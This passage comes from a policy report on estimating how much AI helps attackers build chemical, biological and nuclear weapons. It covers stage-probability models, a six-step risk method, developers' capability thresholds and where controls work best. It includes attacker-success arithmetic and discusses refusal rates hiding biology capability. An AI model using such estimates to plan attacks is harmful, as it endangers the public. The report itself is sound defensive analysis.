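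An assessor can avoid most of the error by calculating each class of actor separately and adding the results. Anterola and colleagues set up their biological analysis this way, with stage probabilities that depend on the actor's skill. Some error remains because people within a class also differ.

### Repeated attempts and alternative routes

Someone who fails at a stage may try again. If each try at the third stage has a 0.1 chance of success and the actor can make five independent tries, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 0.41. The chance of completing the whole path rises from 0.009 to 0.037. If AI then makes the work fast enough for ten tries in the same time, the chance of passing the stage rises to 0.65, although no single try is more likely to succeed. A test that recorded only the success rate per try would show no uplift.

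Real tries are rarely independent. An actor who lacks an essential skill may fail every time, while one who learns from each failure may improve faster than this calculation implies. Each try also costs money and gives the authorities another chance to notice. In the harm formula, repeated tries at one stage belong in P and new attempts at the whole path belong in N, and an assessor has to avoid counting the same try in both.

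The same arithmetic applies when a stage can succeed by more than one route. If two independent routes have chances of success of 0.1 and 0.2, an actor who can try both has a chance of 1 − (0.9 × 0.8), or 0.28. An assessor who entered only the better route would use 0.2. Anterola and colleagues warn that treating acquisition or delivery as a single obstacle understates the risk of a biological attack to the extent that alternative routes exist. They acknowledge that experts have not settled how many routes there are, and that the number probably depends on the actor.

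Sometimes choosing one route rules out the others, for instance because a failure would expose the attacker. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a separate case. The chance of completing the stage is then just the chance that the chosen route succeeds, so adding routes helps the attacker only if one of them is more likely to succeed than the existing ones.

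### Time

Multiplying probabilities does not show when an actor would finish. Suppose two tasks run side by side, one taking two years and the other five, and a final task takes one year after both are done. Halving the two-year task saves no time, because the project still takes six years. Halving the five-year task cuts the total to three and a half years. Cutting that task to less than two years would bring no further benefit, because the final task would still have to wait for the two-year task.

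Faster work can also make success more likely. If the authorities have a 10 per cent chance of discovering the project each year, the project has a 53 per cent chance of staying undiscovered for six years and a 69 per cent chance of staying undiscovered for three and a half. The shorter schedule therefore raises the overall chance of success by 30 per cent, even if the technical work is no more likely to succeed.

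### The dispute over multiplying stages

Analysts were arguing about multiplied probabilities long before anyone applied them to AI. *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk* (Downes and Hobbs, 2017) reports estimates of the annual chance of a nuclear terrorist attack that range from one in three billion to more than one in two. The lowest came from the political scientist John Mueller and the highest from Graham Allison, although Allison's 2004 book said an attack was "more likely than not" over a whole decade. Spread evenly over ten years, that is about 7 per cent a year, which is still roughly 200 million times Mueller's estimate.

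Mueller considered each step that a terrorist group would have to complete. Multiplying the chances of many steps can give a tiny probability even when no single step looks hopeless. Twenty steps with one chance in three each give about one in 3.5 billion. Ten such steps give one in 59,000, so an analyst who divides the same path into more steps has to give each one a higher chance, and can easily fail to raise it enough. A group that has already overcome fifteen serious obstacles is plainly capable, and its chance at the sixteenth is probably much better than that of a group just starting out.

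Matthew Bunn, who took the threat much more seriously, also multiplied stages. His model gave a 29 per cent chance of an attack within a decade, or a little over 3 per cent a year. He estimated a chance of about 30 per cent a year that a group would try to buy nuclear material on the black market, and a 20 per cent chance that such an attempt would succeed. Downes and Hobbs point out that his evidence was that two groups, Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, had tried and neither had succeeded. Bunn acknowledged this limitation. He and Mueller therefore disagreed mostly about what figures to use, and the same method allowed results that differed by a factor of about a hundred million.

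Michael Levi's objection was more fundamental. He analysed the defences against nuclear terrorism as one layered system and rejected the assumption that all groups build up skill in the same way. His approach makes it easier to account for trade-offs between obstacles. For example, a group that recruits more specialists may find the technical work easier but also run a greater risk that someone informs on it. Assigning a fixed probability to each step leaves out this connection.

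The US National Research Council raised a related problem in 2008, when it reviewed the Department of Homeland Security's model of bioterrorism risk. The department had used event trees, which set out a sequence of events and attach a probability to each. Engineers had developed the technique for systems such as nuclear reactors, but terrorists, unlike reactor parts, adapt to defences. After airports introduced metal detectors, hijackings fell, but groups turned to hostage-taking and assassination, with a similar loss of life. The council concluded that the probabilities of adversaries' choices "should be the outputs of analysis, not required input parameters".

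That criticism applies more strongly to some terms than to others. A group's decision to attack, and its choice of route, may change when defences or AI systems change. Whether a person with given training can complete a given task depends mostly on ability, and experiments can provide some evidence about that. An assessor can answer part of the council's objection by multiplying the terms only for a specified actor following a specified plan, and analysing separately how the actor would choose that plan. The separation is imperfect because actors also change their plans partway through.

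Downes and Hobbs doubt that even this would produce a trustworthy total for nuclear terrorism. They call it a "virtual risk", one with too little relevant data for any analyst to give it a meaningful probability. They still value the models for setting out assumptions and finding where experts disagree. In Bunn's model, for instance, policy could do most by improving the security of fissile material, and that conclusion does not depend on whether the 29 per cent estimate was right.

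A comparison between stages can be more reliable than the total. In the worked example, if an assessor knew only that the chance of success at the third stage was between 0.05 and 0.2, the total could be anywhere from 0.0045 to 0.018. The third stage would still be the hardest, with the most room for improvement, throughout that range.

### Intent and the number of attempts

In the harm formula, intent mainly determines N, the number of attempts. Bajema and Zarka argue that neglecting intent exaggerates the danger from AI and biological weapons and draws attention away from nuclear and chemical weapons. They observe that the information needed to cause biological harm has become more accessible over three decades, yet few non-state actors have moved from interest to action. Most of the experts they interviewed did not expect AI to change most actors' decisions about whether to seek biological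 weapons, even if it lowered some barriers.

They want assessors to link an actor's intent to a specific weapon and objective. A government that wants a deniable means of killing opponents has little use for a weapon of mass destruction, so counting every government interested in biological weapons would overstate how many seek mass casualties. Policy can also target intent. Measures that make a weapon less attractive reduce N even if they leave every technical barrier unchanged.

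The reply is that intent partly depends on ability, since someone who considers a project hopeless may take it up when it starts to look feasible. Murray and colleagues ask experts to consider whether AI would entice less sophisticated attackers, and note that more actors might try as the chance of success rises. Al-Zawahiri's explanation of al-Qaeda's interest in biological weapons supports this view, but it concerned how easy the work was said to be, which may have little to do with what AI can do.

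In an invented example, ten actors make an attempt each year, each with a 0.009 chance of success, so the expected number of successes is 0.09 a year. AI then doubles their chance and attracts five more actors. If the newcomers are as capable as the original ten, expected successes triple to 0.27. If the newcomers each have only a 0.002 chance even with AI's help, the total is 0.19, barely more than the 0.18 expected from the original ten alone. Additional attempts therefore add much to the risk only if at least some of the new actors are reasonably capable.

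The last three decades give Bajema and Zarka some support, but they are a weak test of what AI might do. Easier access to information did not lead to many attempts. But if a lack of materials and hands-on skill held actors back, the information did not make success much more likely, so there was little reason for attempts to increase. A technology that eased those other barriers might affect intent differently. Until there is better evidence, an assessor can calculate the result twice, once with attempts held constant and once with a plausible increase, and report both.

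### A six-step method

Murray and colleagues, who work at the research organisation SaferAI, have turned these ideas into a procedure:

1. Choose scenarios, each combining an actor, a target and a type of attack.
2. Break each scenario down into the number of actors, the attempts each makes in a year, the steps an attempt requires and the harm from a success.
3. Estimate each of these quantities without AI, using historical data, case studies and expert review.
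4. Choose indicators of what an AI system can do, mainly its scores on benchmarks.
5. Have experts estimate how each quantity would change for a system with a given score.
6. Combine the estimates into a range for the overall risk.

AI could attract more people or let the same people try more often. Counting actors separately from attempts per actor lets analysts distinguish these two effects.

The fifth step is the most demanding. Experts look at a benchmark task and imagine an AI system that can reliably solve it but nothing harder. They estimate, for example, how likely an attacker with that system would be to complete a given step. They repeat this for about five levels of difficulty, give a range as well as a best guess, discuss their answers with each other and revise them. One scenario can take up to a month of part-time work. To save effort, Murray and colleagues did not estimate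 uplift for cyberattack steps that already had a more than 85 per cent chance of success without AI. The 1/p rule supports this, since improving such a step could multiply the total by at most 1.18.

In the sixth step, a computer picks a value for every quantity from within the experts' ranges, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. This technique, called Monte Carlo simulation, produces estimates such as "a 10 per cent chance that annual damage exceeds a certain amount". Multiplying single estimates together would not show how uncertain the result is. If each of five stage estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of two, their product could be wrong by a factor of 32 in either direction. Unrelated errors partly cancel, so the typical error would be nearer a factor of five. Errors that share a cause, such as an expert's general optimism, cancel much less, so each run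 of the simulation uses one expert's figures throughout.

The method still omits some factors that matter for weapons. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that it does not link the number of actors to the chance of success, so it leaves out the feedback from ability to intent. They also say that it probably underestimates total risk when rare events cause most of the harm, and they recommend modelling extreme cases separately. This underestimate is a serious limitation for biological weapons, because the most severe outcomes are the main reason for concern about them.

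The practical experience so far comes from work on cyberattacks. In the companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), human experts went through the full estimation process for one scenario, and language models simulating experts helped extend the work to others. In tests, the simulated experts agreed closely with one of two groups of human experts, so it is unclear how far to trust them where no humans have checked their answers.

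Murray and colleagues also tested whether a human reviewer would notice bad figures. They secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities sent to a cybersecurity expert, and he objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one person in a field with plentiful data. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, lists this work among the few publications that provide a foundation for modelling AI-enabled risks.

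### Why biological weapons have no defensible number yet

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues tried to apply the six steps to cyberattacks and biological attacks, as part of a proposal for common safety thresholds. Cyberattacks happen constantly, so there are damage estimates and incident reports to work from. Researchers can also watch an AI system attempt a complete 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The team's harm figures for cyberattacks were still rough, because they depended on many of the team's own assumptions and on an estimate of global cybercrime damage that could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year.

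For biological weapons, they concluded that the evidence was too thin to support a defensible number. They assigned no values to the number of attempts or the harm per success, so they did not calculate expected harm. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare in the modern era that nobody has observed how often a complete attempt succeeds. Specialists can estimate each stage, but they have no record of outcomes to correct their estimates against. This is close to what Downes and Hobbs mean by a virtual risk, although Anterola and colleagues are more hopeful that structured expert estimates will eventually be useful.

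The available measurements are also concentrated in the wrong places. Some tests of written knowledge are saturated, and others cover laboratory troubleshooting, but none of the indicators they reviewed deals specifically with delivery. They regard Anthropic's planning trials as the closest to covering the whole path, but outsiders cannot repeat them. They also found no published expert study of biological attacks that both estimated every stage separately against an explicit baseline and was accepted across companies. A European consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI is working on such estimates, with SaferAI responsible for the risk modelling.

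Multiplying the stages' probabilities does offer some reassurance, because if the physical stages have very low chances of success, large gains in planning and information hardly change the overall chance. Anterola and colleagues caution that this could be temporary, because laboratory automation and design tools may be lowering the later barriers, and alternative routes make some stages less of an obstacle than a single figure suggests. They therefore want future estimates to focus on acquisition, weaponisation and delivery.

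They also sketch what a usable test would require. Simulations would compare the chance of completing the path with and without AI, and a system would exceed the limit if gains at those harder stages pushed the ratio past a preset value near the top of the simulated range. They suggest a doubling as a possible value, based on Anthropic's trials. But Anthropic's figure was a ratio of scores on written protocols, so applying it to probabilities would need a separate justification.

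Murray and colleagues note that the lack of attacks sets an upper limit on the past risk, but the limit is loose. Thirty years without a successful attack of a given kind is still compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with an underlying rate of up to one every ten years. The record also covers a period almost entirely without capable AI systems, so it limits estimates of the baseline risk but not of the uplift from AI.

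## Turning the judgement into thresholds and controls

Nobody can yet put a defensible number on the biological risk from an AI model, but developers still have to decide whether to release their models. They rely on capability thresholds, which describe in words what a model would have to be able to do before the company strengthens its safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls these conditional, or "if-then", commitments. To write the "if" part, a developer has to choose an actor, a kind of weapon, a set of stages and a comparison, just as any other assessor does.

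### What the thresholds cover

The table compares the wording in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). CB-1 and CB-2 are the usual short names for Anthropic's two thresholds.

| Threshold | Actor | Weapons and part of the path | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons (CB-1) | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Chemical and biological; creating or obtaining a weapon and deploying it | None stated |
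| Anthropic, novel weapons (CB-2) | A team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs | Chemical and biological; from designing the agent to spreading it | The best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Known chemical and biological threats; creating them | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or the model working without people | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or the full engineering or synthesis of a biological one | None stated |
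| Google, CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | All four kinds; development, preparation or execution | No generative AI |

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold and OpenAI's High threshold both concern people with some technical training, but CB-1 includes deploying the weapon, while High requires only help with creating a known threat. A model that enabled novices to produce a weapon but gave them no help with delivering it could therefore reach High and fall short of CB-1. OpenAI's tests cover all five stages of its scheme, including release, so they go beyond what its threshold requires.

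For novel weapons, Anthropic assumes that the main bottleneck for a well-funded team is a shortage of world-leading specialists, of whom there may be only hundreds. A model crosses the CB-2 threshold if it could do such a specialist's job throughout a project to develop a weapon that could cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it either enables an expert to develop the new threat or, when connected to suitable equipment, does the work by itself. The second case is automation rather than uplift in the usual sense, because no person's ability has increased.

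Google defines its actors by their resources, not their training, so a microbiologist and a beginner who both have little money fall into the same class. Its threshold applies when a model gives these actors uplift "in reference scenarios" that results in additional expected harm at a severe scale. The definition doesn't describe these scenarios or list the stages they include. Google also has a lower "tracked" level for harm that would be significant but not severe.

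Three of the five thresholds name a baseline for comparison, and none of these baselines changes as new models appear. This prevents small increases in capability from adding up unnoticed, as they can when a developer compares each release only with the previous one. But competitors' models can still affect which safeguards a company chooses. Google considers whether a public model with the same capability already has weaker protection. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm this rigorously, judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and announce the change, and it must remain more protective than the competitor. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to oversee the company, must approve a risk report if an argument based on competitors'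 models plays a major role in it. A model could therefore give far more help than the tools of 2021 and still be released with lighter safeguards because of what other companies had released.

Nuclear and radiological weapons get less attention. Google's threshold covers them, but Anthropic's current policy has no threshold for either. It mentions weapons development only as an example under a separate threshold for automated research. OpenAI calls them a "research category", which means it studies them without setting a High or Critical level. It reasons that a nuclear weapon requires classified expertise, fissile material and specialised equipment, and that nobody can study the problem fully outside a classified setting. This is a good argument for nuclear weapons but a poor one for radiological weapons, which need no fissile material. Radiological planning was also the only domain in which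 Amazon's study found material uplift. A better reason for giving radiological weapons lower priority is that most dirty bombs would probably cause far less harm than OpenAI sets out to prevent.

### How much harm counts

OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. California's SB 53 sets a much lower threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. One way a model could contribute, under the statute, is by giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

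New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. New York later amended the act to bring it closer to California's, so the 100-person figure may differ in the amended text.

The lower legal threshold for harm has not lowered the capability at which OpenAI acts. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with California's SB 53 and European rules, refers to more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in damage, omitting the serious injuries that SB 53 also counts. But its two upper tiers for CBRN repeat the High and Critical wording almost exactly, and describe only chemical and biological threats. A chemical attack that seriously injured 60 people would meet the legal definition of harm but be far too small to meet OpenAI's own. SB 53 requires large developers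 to publish how they assess such risks, but lets them set the thresholds.

### What the developers have decided

Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as a precaution. It later made a firmer judgement about Claude Mythos Preview, which it thought had probably crossed CB-1, according to *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2.

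That conclusion depends on the exact wording of CB-2, which Anthropic had changed two weeks earlier. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on a site that tracks companies' terms, says the older version concerned assistance to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under the version in force from 26 May, a model meets the threshold if it could replace a world-leading specialist. Anthropic (2026) said the revision would better track the threat it was worried about, and according to ConductAtlas it regards the change as a clarification. Both may be true, but replacing a specialist looks like a harder test than assisting a team. Outsiders can't tell whether Mythos 5 would have crossed the earlier threshold.

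These decisions also depend on whose opinion the company follows. The chemistry experts it consulted for its September 2026 system card disagreed widely about how much Mythos 5.1 would help.

OpenAI first treated a system as High in biology and chemistry in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, and described this as a precaution. It was still using that level on 30 October 2026, when it released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) gives the results of one test, on knowledge related to biological risk:

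| Measure | GPT-Rosalind-6 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Questions refused | 9.4% | 29.2% |
| Correct, with refusals counted as wrong | 78.3% | 63.3% |

OpenAI treats a score of 80 per cent as an indication of High capability, so GPT-Rosalind-6 at first fell just short. The company then counted every refusal as a correct answer, to estimate the ability that safety training might be hiding, and the score rose to 85 per cent. After this adjustment, the model passed the threshold for High on three of four evaluations. The adjustment is cautious and reasonable, but a reader who saw only one of the two scores could misjudge whether the model had reached the threshold.

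The two models have the same weights, the learned numbers that determine what a model can do. GPT-Rosalind-6 scored higher because it refused less often, not because it knew more biology. OpenAI accepts the extra risk but controls who may use the model. An organisation must show a legitimate purpose, restrict access to authorised users and have qualified people review results before they inform an experiment. A capability threshold alone would not distinguish the two products, even though they offer an anonymous user very different amounts of help.

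### Acting before uplift is shown

OpenAI can classify a model as High without finding that it helps novices build weapons. It writes that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had, even without direct evidence. It adds that some tests can rule out a dangerous capability, but that a high score on them doesn't establish that the model has it.

One argument for this policy is that tests tend to underestimate what a model can do. After release, users find better ways to prompt it, and developers connect it to new tools. Both OpenAI and its later framework therefore treat a single round of testing as a lower bound on capability. Trials with people are also slow, and a small one can easily miss a real effect. A company that waited for a conclusive laboratory trial might have replaced the model before the results came in.

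Safeguards also take time to build. OpenAI announced in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected coming models to reach High and was already preparing protections. Google sets "alert thresholds" below its critical level to warn it that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. Early action matters most for open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall them.

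However, cautious filters block students and researchers whose questions resemble an attacker's. Precaution also makes the label less informative. OpenAI's models have improved a great deal since July 2025, but their biology classification has not changed. Someone who knows only that a model is "High" cannot tell whether the company has evidence of uplift or merely lacks evidence against it.

Caution would also be far more disruptive at the next level. OpenAI requires strong safeguards before it releases a High model, but for a Critical one it would halt further development until it had specified adequate protections. A company that can't rule out High has little reason to resist the label, since it can add filters and carry on, but one that can't rule out Critical has a strong incentive to find the evidence unconvincing. These requirements may change before any model reaches Critical in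 biology. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, after one of its models approached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

### Thresholds that developers judge themselves

The people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold mostly work for the company that wants to sell it. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy normally make the final decision. Google assigns the decision to "the appropriate governance function".

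Critics object to vague wording as well as to self-interest. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's High threshold could mean enabling 0.01 per cent of novices to create a weapon or enabling all of them. The phrase "significantly help" in Anthropic's CB-1 is similarly vague. Amazon's study turned such words into numbers, but Amazon and its contractor chose those numbers.

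*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomes the new tracked level but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, similarly finds that Anthropic's risk reports still depend largely on what the company chooses to report. GovAI nevertheless prefers a company that is honest about its constraints to one that makes promises it won't keep. It worries that other developers will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

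Developers can reply that nobody else is yet in a position to judge, because they know their models best and no outside body has an accepted test for biological uplift. That is a fair reason to let companies do the measuring, but it doesn't explain why they should also make the final decision about what the measurements mean. Anthropic accepts much of this, and writes that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are good enough.

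Outside review is still limited. Anthropic's policy requires a full external review when a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Crossing CB-1 or CB-2 does not trigger a review. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced a pilot in which four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, will carry out assessments inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists alignment, safeguards and monitoring as the subjects. The assessments could show whether OpenAI's protections work, but checking the company's judgement of biological uplift would require a different kind of review.

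### Choosing where to put controls

A threshold governs only what one company does with one model. Governments can intervene at many more points, and in 1993 OTA said the best control points are the stages that are particularly hard to master without outside help.

Halving the chance of success at any stage, hard or easy, halves the chance of completing the path, so a control's value depends on how far it can lower the chance of passing its stage. In an invented example, an actor has a 50 per cent chance of passing one stage with a supplier's help and a 5 per cent chance without it. Cutting off the supplier reduces the overall chance of success by nine-tenths. At another stage, the same actor has a 50 per cent chance with help and a 45 per cent chance alone, so cutting off the help reduces the overall chance by only a tenth. Even a very difficult stage is therefore a poor control point if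 the actor can get through it unaided. A fairly easy stage may be a good one if everyone has to go to the same few suppliers.

| Control | Where it acts | What it aims to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Acquisition and production | A state secretly diverting nuclear material from peaceful use |
| Export controls | Acquisition, and some technical know-how | A weapons programme buying sensitive goods or technology abroad |
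| Chemical precursor controls | Acquisition | Someone obtaining important ingredients for a prohibited purpose |
| Gene-synthesis screening | Acquisition | A customer without a legitimate need ordering dangerous genetic material |
| Safeguards on AI models | Development, and advice at later stages | A user getting a model's help with a weapon |

Nuclear weapons fit the rule best, because few actors can produce fissile material alone. Under international safeguards, inspectors check states' declarations and account for the material, so other governments have a chance to respond if some goes missing. Export controls rely on a weapons programme's dependence on foreign suppliers. A government that requires a licence can refuse a sale and also learns who is trying to buy.

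Governments can't simply ban the ingredients of chemical weapons, because many of them also go into ordinary products. Controls therefore focus on what the chemicals are for, through declarations, inspections and restrictions on certain transfers. Gene-synthesis screening applies the same idea to DNA. A company that makes DNA to order can check both the sequence and the customer before shipping it.

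OTA's rule also helps explain what safeguards on AI models can achieve. For a novice who can't make a workable plan alone, the model is the outside help, and a refusal removes it. A state programme with its own specialists depends on the model much less, so the same refusal matters less. On this reasoning, developers' safeguards do most against the actors described in CB-1 and High. For the better-resourced teams in CB-2, Anthropic plans protections that are at least as strong and cover a wider range of uses. It also intends to recommend ways for policymakers to detect such threats early and respond to them.

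### Physical controls or information?

If AI makes planning and technical advice easy to get, the remaining obstacles are materials, equipment and practical skill. Some analysts conclude that governments should focus on these obstacles. Physical controls have the advantage of working the same way whichever model an actor has used, including one run at home without safeguards. They also don't depend on a developer's judgement of its own product. Much of the relevant science is already public, so restricting what models may explain can inconvenience many researchers while keeping little from an attacker.

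Protecting the information-heavy stages as well can reduce risk even when physical controls already stop most attempts. Suppose that physical controls stop 90 of every 100 attempts that would otherwise succeed, and that safeguards on models would independently stop half of all such attempts. Adding the safeguards would cut the number that succeed from ten to five, which is only five fewer attacks but half the remaining risk. The benefit would be smaller if the people who get past one control are also good at getting past the other, which is likely among skilled actors.

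The argument is stronger for biology, because biological equipment is in ordinary use and governments can't guard it as they guard plutonium. OpenAI calls physical access to laboratories and sensitive materials a barrier, but not an absolute one. Most physical controls also apply only once an actor starts buying, whereas a company that watches for misuse of its model may notice a worrying project before then.

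The balance between controls on materials and safeguards on AI models should therefore differ by weapon. For nuclear weapons, nearly all the protection comes from controlling material, and restrictions on chatbots add little against actors who cannot obtain it. For chemical weapons, controls on precursors should come first, with model safeguards as a supplement. For biological weapons, neither kind of control substitutes well for the other, so spending on both is easier to justify.

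The distinction may not last. OpenAI already tests whether its models can order materials online, and its Critical level covers a model that runs the equipment itself. Once a system can do these things, refusing a request blocks physical work as well as advice. Suppliers that check their customers may also be dealing with an AI agent acting for someone they have never met.
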